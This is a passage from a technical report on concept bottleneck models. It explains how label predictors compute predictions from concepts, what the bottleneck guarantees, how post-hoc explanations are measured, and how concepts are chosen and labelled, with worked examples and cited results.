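| Energy-based CBM | No separate predictor; values between 0 and 1, found together with the label and then rounded | A direct link between picture and label |
| Concept embedding model | One vector per concept, 16 numbers each on CUB | None, but each vector can carry more than its concept |
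| GlanceNet | Continuous latent values | None; the unnamed variables serve only to redraw the picture |

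## How the prediction is computed from the concepts, and what that guarantees

The label predictor f computes a label from a short list of concept values, and its form determines how much of this step a person can follow. In a strict bottleneck, the design's one firm guarantee about the explanation is that f computes the label from these values alone, because it receives no other input.

### Weighted sums

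The label predictor in the sparrow example is linear, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

s = 1·(striped chest) + 2·(warm eyebrow) − 2·(crested head) − 1.5

A concept's contribution is its weight times its value. For the photograph with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.9, 1.6 and −0.2. Together with the constant, they add up to exactly the score, 0.8. Correcting a value changes s by the change in that value times its weight, whatever the other values are.

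Contributions can still mislead. An absent concept contributes nothing, even when its absence decides the matter, as the missing crest does here. A concept can also contribute to the score without ever affecting the answer. With hard concepts, the birder can check all eight possible inputs:

| Striped chest | Warm eyebrow | Crested head | s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | B |
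| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.5 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | B |

The prediction is A exactly when the bird has a warm eyebrow and no crest. The chest has a positive weight but never changes the predicted species when the concepts are discrete. It can change the prediction when the concepts are soft. For example, if the eyebrow is at 0.5 and the crest at 0, s equals the chest value minus 0.5, so the prediction depends only on the chest.

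For a large model, such a table is too big to print. A linear predictor for 112 concepts and 200 species has 22,400 weights, and because it predicts the species with the highest score, a reader has to compare the weights of competing species.

A weighted sum of concepts also cannot solve some tasks. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, compared label predictors on pairs of handwritten digits. The concepts were the identities of the two digits, and the model had a yes/no output for each possible sum. A pair counted as correct only if every output was right, and the linear predictor scored 0%. The output for the sum 8 shows why. Its score must exceed the threshold for the pairs (0, 8) and (1, 7), but not for (0, 7) and (1, 8). The first two scores must therefore total more than twice the threshold, and the last two at most twice the threshold.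 No choice of weights can meet both requirements, because the two totals contain the same four weights and are always equal.

### Trees and logical rules

A decision tree tests one concept at a time and branches on the result. The sparrow table fits into a tree with two tests. If the bird has no warm eyebrow, the tree predicts B. If it has one, the tree tests for a crest and predicts B if there is one and A if there isn't. The tree doesn't test the chest, because the chest doesn't affect the prediction. Trees can also learn the digit sums. However, a tree has no useful gradient, for the same reason that the threshold for hard concepts has none, so researchers have to fit it separately from the encoder, using either true concept values or the encoder's predictions.

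Debot and colleagues designed a model that learns readable rules by gradient descent, the *concept-based memory reasoner*. In each rule, a concept has one of three roles: the rule requires it, forbids it or ignores it. The rule "warm eyebrow and no crest" requires the eyebrow, forbids the crest and ignores the chest. The model keeps a fixed number of learned rules in a rulebook. A neural network called the selector looks at the picture and gives each rule s a probability p(s | x), and the model evaluates the rules on the concept probabilities:

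p(y = 1 | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · Πᵢ mₛᵢ

Here mₛᵢ is the probability of concept i if rule s requires the concept, one minus that probability if the rule forbids it, and 1 if the rule doesn't include it. For the sparrow photograph, "warm eyebrow and no crest" comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and a second rule, "striped chest and no crest", comes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the selector gives the two rules probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of species A is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.81 ≈ 0.75. With hard concepts, which Debot and colleagues used in their experiments, each rule is either true or false.

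During training the roles are also probabilities, so gradients can be computed. An extra term in the loss favours rules that resemble the positive examples they apply to. After training, the model keeps only the most likely role for each concept. On the digit sums it found all the correct rules in every run, and on a task with coloured digits it learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is even. People can also write rules themselves. Debot and colleagues made the rulebook too small to hold all the correct sums, then added some by hand halfway through training. The model began to use the new rules, and the faulty rules it had learned became correct.

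The complete rulebook is available before anyone uses the model, so a program can check it for unwanted behaviour. In a model of celebrity faces, every wavy-hair rule that could be true required "not bald". The model therefore can't predict wavy hair for a face it has marked as bald, whichever rule the selector picks. An earlier design, the Deep Concept Reasoner of *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), computes a new rule for each input from concept vectors and evaluates it on the concepts' truth values. A user can read the rule for any given input, but there is no complete list of rules to check in advance.

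Debot and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Label predictor | Digit sums | Digit sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | Celebrity faces | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 77.6 | 49.6 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 83.7 |
| Memory reasoner | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 85.1 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 88.7 |

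The memory reasoner's lead in the second column comes from its selector. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the selector to produce any prediction, whatever the concepts are. One rule ignores every concept and is always true, one requires every concept, and one forbids every concept. The selector picks the first rule to predict "yes" and whichever of the other two is false to predict "no". They present this as a strength because the model can then match an unrestricted network even when the concept list is incomplete, but they acknowledge that a selector with these three rules would act as a proxy for the label.

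The memory reasoner's accuracy shows that the selector did carry extra information. Without concepts for 0 and 1, a predictor that uses only the concept values can't distinguish these two digits. If all digits are equally common, 64% of pairs contain neither. Another 32% contain one of them and 4% contain two, and in both cases the best guess is right half the time. Such a predictor could therefore reach at most 82% accuracy, but the memory reasoner reached 94.7%. Its rules correctly show how it used the concepts, but not why the selector, a neural network, chose a particular rule.

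### A shortcut in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used a readable predictor to find a fault that other methods had missed. They built agents for nine Atari video games. The first concept layer lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. A second layer applies fixed functions to them, such as the distance between two objects. Most of these concepts are numbers rather than yes/no values. They first trained a small neural network to choose actions from the concepts by trial and error, then fitted a decision tree to imitate it. The tree plays the game, so its branches are the agent's actual policy. These agents scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine games.

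In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The opponent's paddle is also a steadier signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

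Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The scores of the tree and of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game fell to the level of random play. Post-hoc importance maps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Retraining without the opponent in the list of objects produced an agent that could play both versions.

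The tree also revealed a problem in Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo. The agent stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earns more points. An extra reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo led the agent to complete the level.

The choice of concepts affects how useful a tree can be. Each branch compares one value with a threshold, so a tree can't easily subtract one position from another. Leaving out the second concept layer hurt the tree agents in six of the nine games, but significantly affected the neural versions in only one. The object positions came almost without error from the games' memory, so the experiments avoided most of the difficulty of recognising concepts. They therefore provide good evidence for readable label predictors, but little evidence about encoders that have to find concepts in photographs.

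### What the bottleneck guarantees

If f receives only the concept values, then for any two inputs x and x′:

if g(x) = g(x′), then f(g(x)) = f(g(x′))

The proof is that a function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. If a photograph of a bird in a reed bed and a museum drawing both produce 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, both get a score of 0.8 and the prediction A. The background, the lighting and the rest of the bird can affect the prediction only by changing one of those three numbers.

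In terms of information theory, the guarantee is

I(Ŷ; X | Ĉ) = 0

where Ŷ is the prediction, X the input and Ĉ the list of concept values that f receives. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the input still reveals about the prediction to someone who already knows the concept values. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a variable with this property *conditionally interpretable*.

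The guarantee requires no training and no test data, and it holds for pictures unlike any the model has processed, even when f is a deep neural network that nobody can interpret. A user can therefore study f separately from the encoder, and the eight rows of the sparrow table cover every possible photograph. When the table is too long to print, a user needs weights, branches or rules to learn how f behaves in general. If f is uninterpretable, the user can only try individual cases.

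The guarantee concerns the model's prediction, not the true species. If two birds of different species share all three concept values, the model will be wrong about at least one of them. The true label is independent of the picture, given the concepts, only if the concept set is complete. Completeness depends on the birds and the chosen concepts, so no architecture can ensure it.

### Where the guarantee stops

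The guarantee covers the values that f receives, which may differ from the values on the user's screen. Suppose the encoder returns 0.9, 0.55 and 0.1 for one photograph and 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4 for another. The scores are 0.3 and −0.6, so the model predicts A for the first and B for the second. If the program rounds the values for display, the birder sees the same explanation, "striped chest, warm eyebrow, no crest", for both predictions.

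Shortening an explanation causes the same problem. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compare a picture with prototypes, which are stored pieces of training pictures, and add up the weighted similarities. These networks usually show only the most similar prototypes as the explanation. In an illustration from the paper, a penguin matches the prototype "royal penguin's beak" with a strength of 8, more than any other, and the class scores are 115 for royal penguin and 47 for emperor penguin. A second picture matches the same beak just as strongly but also matches two emperor prototypes, with strengths of 6 and 7. The scores are now 115 for royal and 137 for emperor, so the network predicts emperor penguin, but the explanation still shows only the royal penguin's beak.

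Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the strongest prototypes a user would have to see before the prediction followed from them. The average was 8.8 on handwritten digits, 24.9 on photographs of cars and 239 on the CUB birds. The ten prototypes customarily shown were therefore usually too few.

The same test works for a linear CBM, whose concepts, unlike prototypes, are user-specified. With the hard values 1, 1 and 0, showing only the eyebrow and the crest is enough, because s lies between 0.5 and 1.5 whatever the chest value is. With the soft values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the user also needs to see the chest, because s could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.9 given only the first two concepts.

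The guarantee does not hold if the model has a side channel, such as the memory reasoner's selector or the picture-dependent weights of the 2018 self-explaining network. Barbiero and colleagues point out that when the parameters of f depend on the picture, only the concepts and parameters together determine the prediction. A faithful explanation of such a model has to report both, and even then it does not explain how the picture produced those parameters.

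The proof does not depend on what the concepts mean. It would still hold if someone swapped the labels "striped chest" and "crested head", or if the "striped chest" unit responded to reeds.

### Bounds on what concepts leave out

Some methods keep a trained network and look for concepts in its latent space. Some of the network's information may lie outside these concepts, so they are not guaranteed to account for the prediction, as they would be with a strict bottleneck. Kůr and colleagues derived limits on how much of the network's output the concepts can fail to account for.

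Let z be the network's latent vector for an input, and let t be the rest of the network, so that its output is t(z). An encoder E turns z into concept values, and a decoder D tries to rebuild z from them. Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each of them a root mean square over the inputs:

- The *reconstruction error*, RE, is the distance between z and its rebuilt version D(E(z)).
- The *fidelity error*, FE, is the difference between the network's output t(z) and the output from the rebuilt vector, t(D(E(z))).
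- The *model completeness error*, MCE, is the smallest error that any function could achieve when it predicts t(z) from the concept values alone.

The errors satisfy

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

where L is the *Lipschitz constant* of t, which means that moving z by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The first inequality holds because decoding and then applying t is one of the functions that MCE allows, so the best function can't do worse. The second follows from the definition of L.

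For a small example, suppose z has two coordinates and t(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂. L is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. The only concept is the first coordinate, and the decoder fills in 0 for the second. Four inputs are equally common:

| z | Network's output | Output from the rebuilt vector | Best prediction from the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
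| (1, 0.2) | 3.8 | 3 | 3.4 |

The reconstruction is off by 0.2 for half the inputs, so RE is √0.02 ≈ 0.14 and L · RE is about 0.71. The output is off by 0.8 for the same inputs, so FE is about 0.57. The best possible function of the concept returns the midpoint of the two outputs that share a concept value, so it is always off by 0.4. The chain is therefore 0.4 ≤ 0.57 ≤ 0.71.

Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts on a standard image network. The bounds held in every case but were loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of L · RE just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. This was mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the concepts preserve the output, but they may still preserve it when the error is large.

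In a CBM, f receives the concept values themselves as its latent vector, so nothing has to be rebuilt and all three errors are zero. This follows from the bottleneck, which guarantees that the concept values determine the model's output. It doesn't imply that the concept set is complete in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because the errors don't depend on the true species. Kůr and colleagues also stress that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

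Their framework also shows when contributions add up exactly. Two of the several ways to define a concept's contribution are *insertion*, which starts with all concept values at zero and adds one concept, and *occlusion*, which starts with the full list and sets one concept to zero. If the output is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant, both methods give weight times value, so the contributions and the constant add up to the output.

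For other functions they generally don't. Suppose the sparrow model reports the probability σ(s) instead of the score s. The photograph's score of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.69, and the probability with all concepts at zero is 0.18. Occlusion gives contributions of 0.21, 0.38 and −0.04, which add up to 0.74 with the 0.18 when summed before rounding. Insertion gives 0.17, 0.34 and −0.03, for a total of 0.67 calculated the same way. Neither total equals 0.69, so a program meant to show exact contributions should show them for the score. Kůr and colleagues also derived an error bound for curved functions, but in their tests it was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error.

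### Post-hoc explanations have to be measured

An explanation is guaranteed to account for the model's output with zero error only when it is part of the model. Researchers have to measure how well a post-hoc concept explanation accounts for the output, and the result depends on how they measure it.

A common test deletes the most important concepts and checks how much the prediction changes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) object in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that it is unclear how to delete one concept without disturbing others. They add that the altered input may be unlike anything the network was trained on, so its response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also used a deletion test on the self-explaining network, setting one concept's relevance to zero.

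Kumar and Ahuja instead try to compute the network's output from the explanation. For each class, their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept value by its importance in the explanation and adds up the products. It then compares the results with the network's own outputs. One version of the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Kumar and Ahuja chose a plain sum because a person who reads the explanation has to do the same calculation mentally. If recovering the output took another neural network, the reader would still have to understand that network.

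They checked the measure on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the weights of the network's own final layer, and SURF gave it an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. Two older measures failed the check. One gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it never used the importances. The other, in its original form, measured the perfect explanation as reproducing the network's top class for only 9% of pictures and the completely random one for 97.6%.

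Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven post-hoc methods that discover concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, on a network that recognises objects in photographs. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195, and the other six methods ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. Four of the seven matched the network's top class for about 99% of pictures, including one with an error of 0.628. Agreement on the top class is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation accounts for the rest of the output. Kumar and Ahuja attribute the errors mainly to finding concepts separately for each class, using only pictures of that class, because such concepts describe other pictures badly. Some methods also rely on an unnamed remainder that the explanation can't show.

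SURF applies only to a network's final layer, and its results depend on the requirement that a plain sum should be enough. That requirement seems fair for explanations presented as lists of weighted concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja write that building the explanation into the model removes the need for such checks. This is true of a linear CBM that displays exactly the values it uses, for which SURF would be zero. If the program rounds the values for display, the error is no longer zero. SURF also can't detect misnamed units, because it doesn't test what a concept means.

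### Defining an interpretable model

In 2025, Barbiero and colleagues tried to combine these requirements into one definition. They propose that a model is interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same answer. In the first, the model makes a prediction and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer. They call this agreement *inference equivariance*. The hard sparrow model meets the definition for a birder who uses the rule "warm eyebrow and no crest", because the rule gives the right answer in all eight rows.

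Under this definition, interpretability depends on the user and is a matter of degree, since the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. Testing this agreement directly would mean checking every possible input, which is infeasible for images. Even a 10 by 10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues prove that fewer checks are enough only if the prediction depends on the input solely through a smaller set of concepts, these concepts keep the information that the task needs, and the translation is sound, meaning that a translated name applies to the same objects as the original.

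They also show that both routes can agree even if a model has swapped the meanings of "zero" and "one", because a translation can swap them back. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the names are right unless someone fixes the translation in advance.

A year later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argued that predicting a model's output is necessary but not sufficient. Their definition has four conditions:

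- The user can predict the model's outputs (inference equivariance).
- The model's internal variables keep the information that the task needs and discard the rest (information invariance).
- The model's concepts have the same meaning as the user's (concept-closure invariance).
- The model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about (structural invariance).

Structural invariance makes the form of f part of the definition of interpretability. For example, if a model predicts "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a student who can reason only with weighted sums can't reproduce its behaviour, but a researcher who also allows the sum to bend at a certain point can. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. A CBM that uses an unrestricted neural network as f fails this condition because the network has no fixed structure for the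 user to rely on. The CBM keeps the guarantee of the bottleneck but is not interpretable by this definition.

The machine-learning researcher Kevin Murphy argued in 2023 that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions refer explicitly to a user, so a general definition can allow for such differences.

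Barbiero and colleagues' treatment of meaning is less convincing. They write that CBMs satisfy the third condition by construction because these models have to use the user's concepts. But the architecture only provides a unit for each concept's name, and whether the unit matches the concept depends on training. When Koh and colleagues' knee model was trained with too little weight on the concept loss, its units matched the concepts only loosely, even though it had the right architecture. The fourth condition is difficult to apply because Barbiero and colleagues take the class of models that a user can reason about as given. Anyone applying the definition to a radiologist would first have to find out which models the radiologist can reason about.

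## Choosing the concepts and obtaining their labels

The user's list of concepts and the labels used to train the encoder affect whether the concept values are enough for the task and match their names.

### Which concepts, how fine and how many

The user first has to decide which properties to include. A set of concepts is *complete* if it contains all the information in the input that the task needs:

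I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here Y is the true label, X the input and C the list of true concept values. Someone who already knows the concept values would then learn almost nothing more about the label from the input.

Suppose a sparrow belongs to species A if it has a warm eyebrow and no crest, and otherwise to species B. Half of all the photographs show a bird with a warm eyebrow, and a quarter of those birds have a crest. If the birder leaves the crest off the list, a bird without a warm eyebrow is still B, but a bird with one is A with probability 0.75. That uncertainty is 0.81 bits and affects half the photographs, so I(Y; X | C) is 0.41 bits, provided the photographs show the crest clearly. A label predictor given the true values of the two remaining concepts can be right at most 87.5% of the time. A model could beat this limit only through leakage, in which its concept values also carry information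 about the crest. Putting the crest back on the list reduces I(Y; X | C) to zero.

A concept can also be too coarse. "Warm eyebrow" covers both yellow and orange, so it would not distinguish species A, which has a yellow eyebrow, from a third species that differs only in having an orange one. Finer concepts separate more species, but they need more labels, and people are more likely to disagree about yellow and orange than about warm and cold.

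A longer list of concepts is more likely to be complete but harder to read. *AnyBottle* gives an idea of how many concepts a task needs, although an algorithm, not a person, chose its concepts. The method adds one concept at a time, picking each to close the gap to an unrestricted network with the same backbone. To reach 90% of its own final accuracy, the model needed at most 27 concepts on three datasets with ten or twenty classes of animals and objects, but 135 on a dataset with seven types of skin lesion. A person's list would probably have to be longer, because the algorithm could also choose useful patterns that have no name.

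### Labels made by hand

Labelling every CUB photograph for every attribute takes almost 3.7 million yes/no judgements. A new task with other concepts would need a new round of labelling.

The species-level labels that Koh and colleagues used for CUB reduce the effect of individual crowd workers' mistakes, but they also mark features that a photograph doesn't show. A bird facing away from the camera is labelled as having a striped chest if its species has one. The encoder can get that label right only by recognising the species from other parts of the bird, so training rewards a "striped chest" unit that responds to backs and tails.

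These labels also make the concept set look complete. If every species has its own list of 112 values, the list alone identifies the species. When Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) replaced all the predicted concepts with the dataset's labels in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, the model named 99.8% of species correctly. Because the labels describe the species and not the photograph, this result is weak evidence that the visible features are enough to identify a bird.

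Park and colleagues mainly studied mistakes in the labels. They flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, then trained a CBM with a linear label predictor. On CUB, the results were:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
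| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping even 10% of the concept labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Wrong species labels did much less harm. Accuracy fell less on AwA2, a second dataset of animal photographs. With 30% of concept labels flipped, it dropped 9.4 points, compared with 51 on CUB. The last column shows that the noise also damages the label predictor. A model trained with 40% of concept labels flipped was less accurate, even with every concept corrected, than a cleanly trained model without any corrections.

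Species accuracy collapsed even though concept accuracy fell by only 11 points, because the errors were concentrated in a minority of the concepts. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% noise, the model got 39.6% of the values of these concepts right, compared with 98.6% for the others. Park and colleagues suspect that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise obscures the signal from rare ones.

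The figures also fit a simpler explanation. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of the concept labels in CUB are "present". If 20% of birds have a feature and 40% of the labels are flipped, the labels mark it as present in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44% of photographs. Because this is below half, an encoder with little evidence either way matches the labels most often by predicting "absent". That prediction is right for the many features a species lacks and wrong for the few it has, which are often the ones that identify it. The vulnerable concepts of a species may therefore be mostly the features it has.

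To reduce the harm from wrong labels, Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. With 20% label noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. However, it helped by a similar amount with clean labels (from 74.3% to 79.0%), so it seems to improve training in general rather than specifically counter wrong labels.

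### Borrowing labels from other pictures

Most tasks have no concept labels. A frozen-backbone CBM needs fewer of them because it keeps a pretrained network's weights fixed and trains only a concept layer and a label predictor on top. Researchers call these models "post-hoc CBMs" because the concepts are added after the backbone is trained, but their explanations are part of the computation, unlike post-hoc explanations.

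The original version comes from Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept they collected 50 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, which could come from an unrelated dataset. They passed the pictures through the backbone and fitted a concept activation vector vᵢ, the direction that separates the two groups. The value of concept i for a new picture with latent vector h(x) is then

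ĉᵢ = ⟨h(x), vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²

which measures how far the latent vector extends in that direction. Finally, they trained a linear label predictor on the task's own labels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

For a skin-lesion task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues borrowed eight dermatological concepts from a separate image collection. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, their model scored 0.947 at separating benign from malignant lesions, against 0.963 for the original network. They say that it also matched the original on a second lesion collection, but there it scored 0.736 against the original's 0.821.

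Borrowed concepts can lower accuracy when they don't suit the task. On CIFAR-100, a model using 170 general concepts, including objects, textures such as stripes and image qualities such as blurriness, reached 52.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for the original network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the list was too coarse to separate 100 classes. Their hybrid model adds a side channel, a second predictor with direct access to the latent vector. This raised accuracy to 68.0%, but the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

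Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found a way to do without example pictures. CLIP, an image-text model, has separate encoders for pictures and text that give a picture and a matching description similar vectors. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore replace a concept activation vector. The researchers took their concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". With 527 of these concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.0% to 60.0%. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

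### Letting a language model write the list

A language model can also write the list of concepts. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) used GPT-3 to write 500 candidate sentences for each class, which took about five minutes and cost about $0.20 per class. At that rate, the 200 species of CUB would cost about $40.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) combines such a list with machine-made labels. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), GPT-3 generates the concepts in response to prompts, and the method then learns a projection from the backbone's latent space to these concepts. CLIP scores how well each picture matches each concept's description, and training adjusts each concept unit until its outputs across the pictures follow a similar pattern to CLIP's scores. The comparison standardises and cubes both sets of values, which gives the most weight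 to the pictures that match a concept best. A sparse linear layer then computes the label.

Concepts can be labeled without human annotators, but both the list of concepts and their labels can be wrong. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that GPT-3 sometimes misses important concepts and suggests working with a human expert. For small specialist datasets where CLIP may do poorly, such as medical ones, it recommends methods that use existing expert labels. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) still describes the choice of a concept set as an open problem. It notes that a language model usually receives only the class names, so its list may reflect what people write about a class rather than what the pictures show. Its own method classifies written captions of the pictures and extracts the concepts afterwards, so the user no longer specifies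 them.

A user can compare lists of concepts before training. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an image-text model to score how well each picture matches each concept. They then turn each picture's 100 highest scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 match equally well. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average entropy was 3.66 for a list written by GPT-3, 4.50 for a list of Roman law terms and 4.57 for random strings of letters.

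On the birds, however, the human-chosen attributes averaged 4.31 and the Roman-law terms 4.49, a much smaller difference. The image-text model may be unable to distinguish fine details of plumage, in which case a good list gets a bad score. The measure also doesn't test completeness, since concepts can stand out clearly in a picture and still not separate the classes.

### Checking the concepts with an object detector

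Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, criticise label-free models because their concepts often don't match the image, and some, such as "loud music", are not visible. Their own method also gets concepts from a language model, but then uses an object detector to look for each one in the image.

The detector, Grounding DINO, takes a picture and a text description and returns boxes around the matching regions, each with a confidence score. VLG-CBM keeps the boxes above a confidence threshold and labels a concept as present if any box for it remains. It deletes concepts that the detector never finds, which removes most of those that can't be seen in pictures. The concept layer learns from these yes/no labels. VLG-CBM also crops some training pictures to a single box and labels them with only that box's concept, which encourages the units to respond to the right region.

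The detector searches each picture only for the concepts that the language model proposed for that picture's class, which can introduce errors. If the language model lists "striped chest" for species A but not for B, every picture of B gets the label "absent", even when the stripes are visible. The concept labels then depend partly on the species label, as they do in CUB.

### Why random concepts can do as well

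A small example shows how a frozen-backbone CBM can match the original network's accuracy with random directions in place of learned concepts. Suppose the latent vectors have three coordinates, but always have the form

a = (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂)

so they lie in a plane and two numbers determine them. The original network computes the score 3a₁ + a₂, which equals 3z₁ + z₂. Now take two arbitrary directions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and call the resulting values "striped chest" and "crested head":

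c₁ = a₁ + a₃ = 2z₁ + z₂
c₂ = a₂ − a₃ = −z₁

A label predictor can recover both numbers, since z₁ = −c₂ and z₂ = c₁ + 2c₂. The original score is c₁ − c₂, so the "explanation" would be that a striped chest counts for the species and a crest counts against it. The model would be exactly as accurate as the original network.

The general argument of Schmalwasser and colleagues follows the same steps. Let the latent vectors be a = Uz, where z has m coordinates and the columns of U span the subspace, and let the random concepts be c = Pa, where P has K rows. Then c = PUz. If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly has full rank, so the predictor can recover z with the pseudoinverse (PU)⁺, which undoes PU. If W contains the original classifier's weights, the predictor

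h(c) = softmax(W · U(PU)⁺c)

gives exactly the original class probabilities.

Srivastava and colleagues had already derived a bound that doesn't require the latent vectors to lie in a smaller subspace. For k random concepts and a latent space with d coordinates, the expected squared error in reproducing a linear score with weights w satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

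where λ is the largest variance of the latent vectors in any direction. With 512 coordinates, 128 random concepts reduce the bound by a quarter, and 512 reduce it to zero. In practice, fewer may be enough. Latent vectors of real pictures tend to lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, and Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that the number of random directions needed to preserve distances on such a surface grows in proportion to its dimension but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the latent vectors from a curved surface may take a more flexible label predictor than a weighted sum.

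The experiments agree with the theory. On CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew. Models with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones. The rise in accuracy on CIFAR-100 when Yuksekgonul and colleagues went from 170 concepts to 527 may therefore be partly due to simply having more concepts.

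Tapli and colleagues found the same weakness with text. Their linear CBMs stayed above 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 even when the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings. They explain that a linear concept layer followed by a linear label predictor amounts to one linear map from the latent space to the label, and conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. This holds only if there are enough concepts, since a model with three concepts can use at most three directions of the latent space. When they added a non-linear step to the encoder, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points with irrelevant concepts. Accuracy then depended on which concepts were listed, but a unit in such a model can still be misnamed.

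Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each decision can use. They measure this with the *number of effective concepts*, the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. A model limited to five concepts per class can't rebuild hundreds of latent coordinates, so its accuracy depends more on how informative each concept is. At this limit, VLG-CBM was 4.27 to 51.09 points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. The limit makes comparisons between models fairer, but a concept can still be informative and misnamed, like the "striped chest" unit that responds to reeds.

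### Labels from a shifted dataset

Borrowed labels can be correct and still teach the encoder the wrong direction. If the striped pictures show fabrics and zebras, the direction that separates them from plain pictures may not separate striped birds from plain ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the resulting error with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½·d + Ω + λ

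J_task is the average absolute error of the concept predictions on the task's pictures, and J_aux is the same error on the borrowed (auxiliary) pictures. Ω allows for the limited number of examples. Here λ is the combined error of the single concept layer that does best on both sets of pictures. The remaining term, d, measures how different the two sets are. To estimate it, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell latent vectors from the two sets apart and record its error rate ε:

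d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d is 1.8, which adds 0.9 to the bound. The error on a yes/no concept can't exceed 1, so the bound is almost uninformative for datasets that are easy to tell apart.

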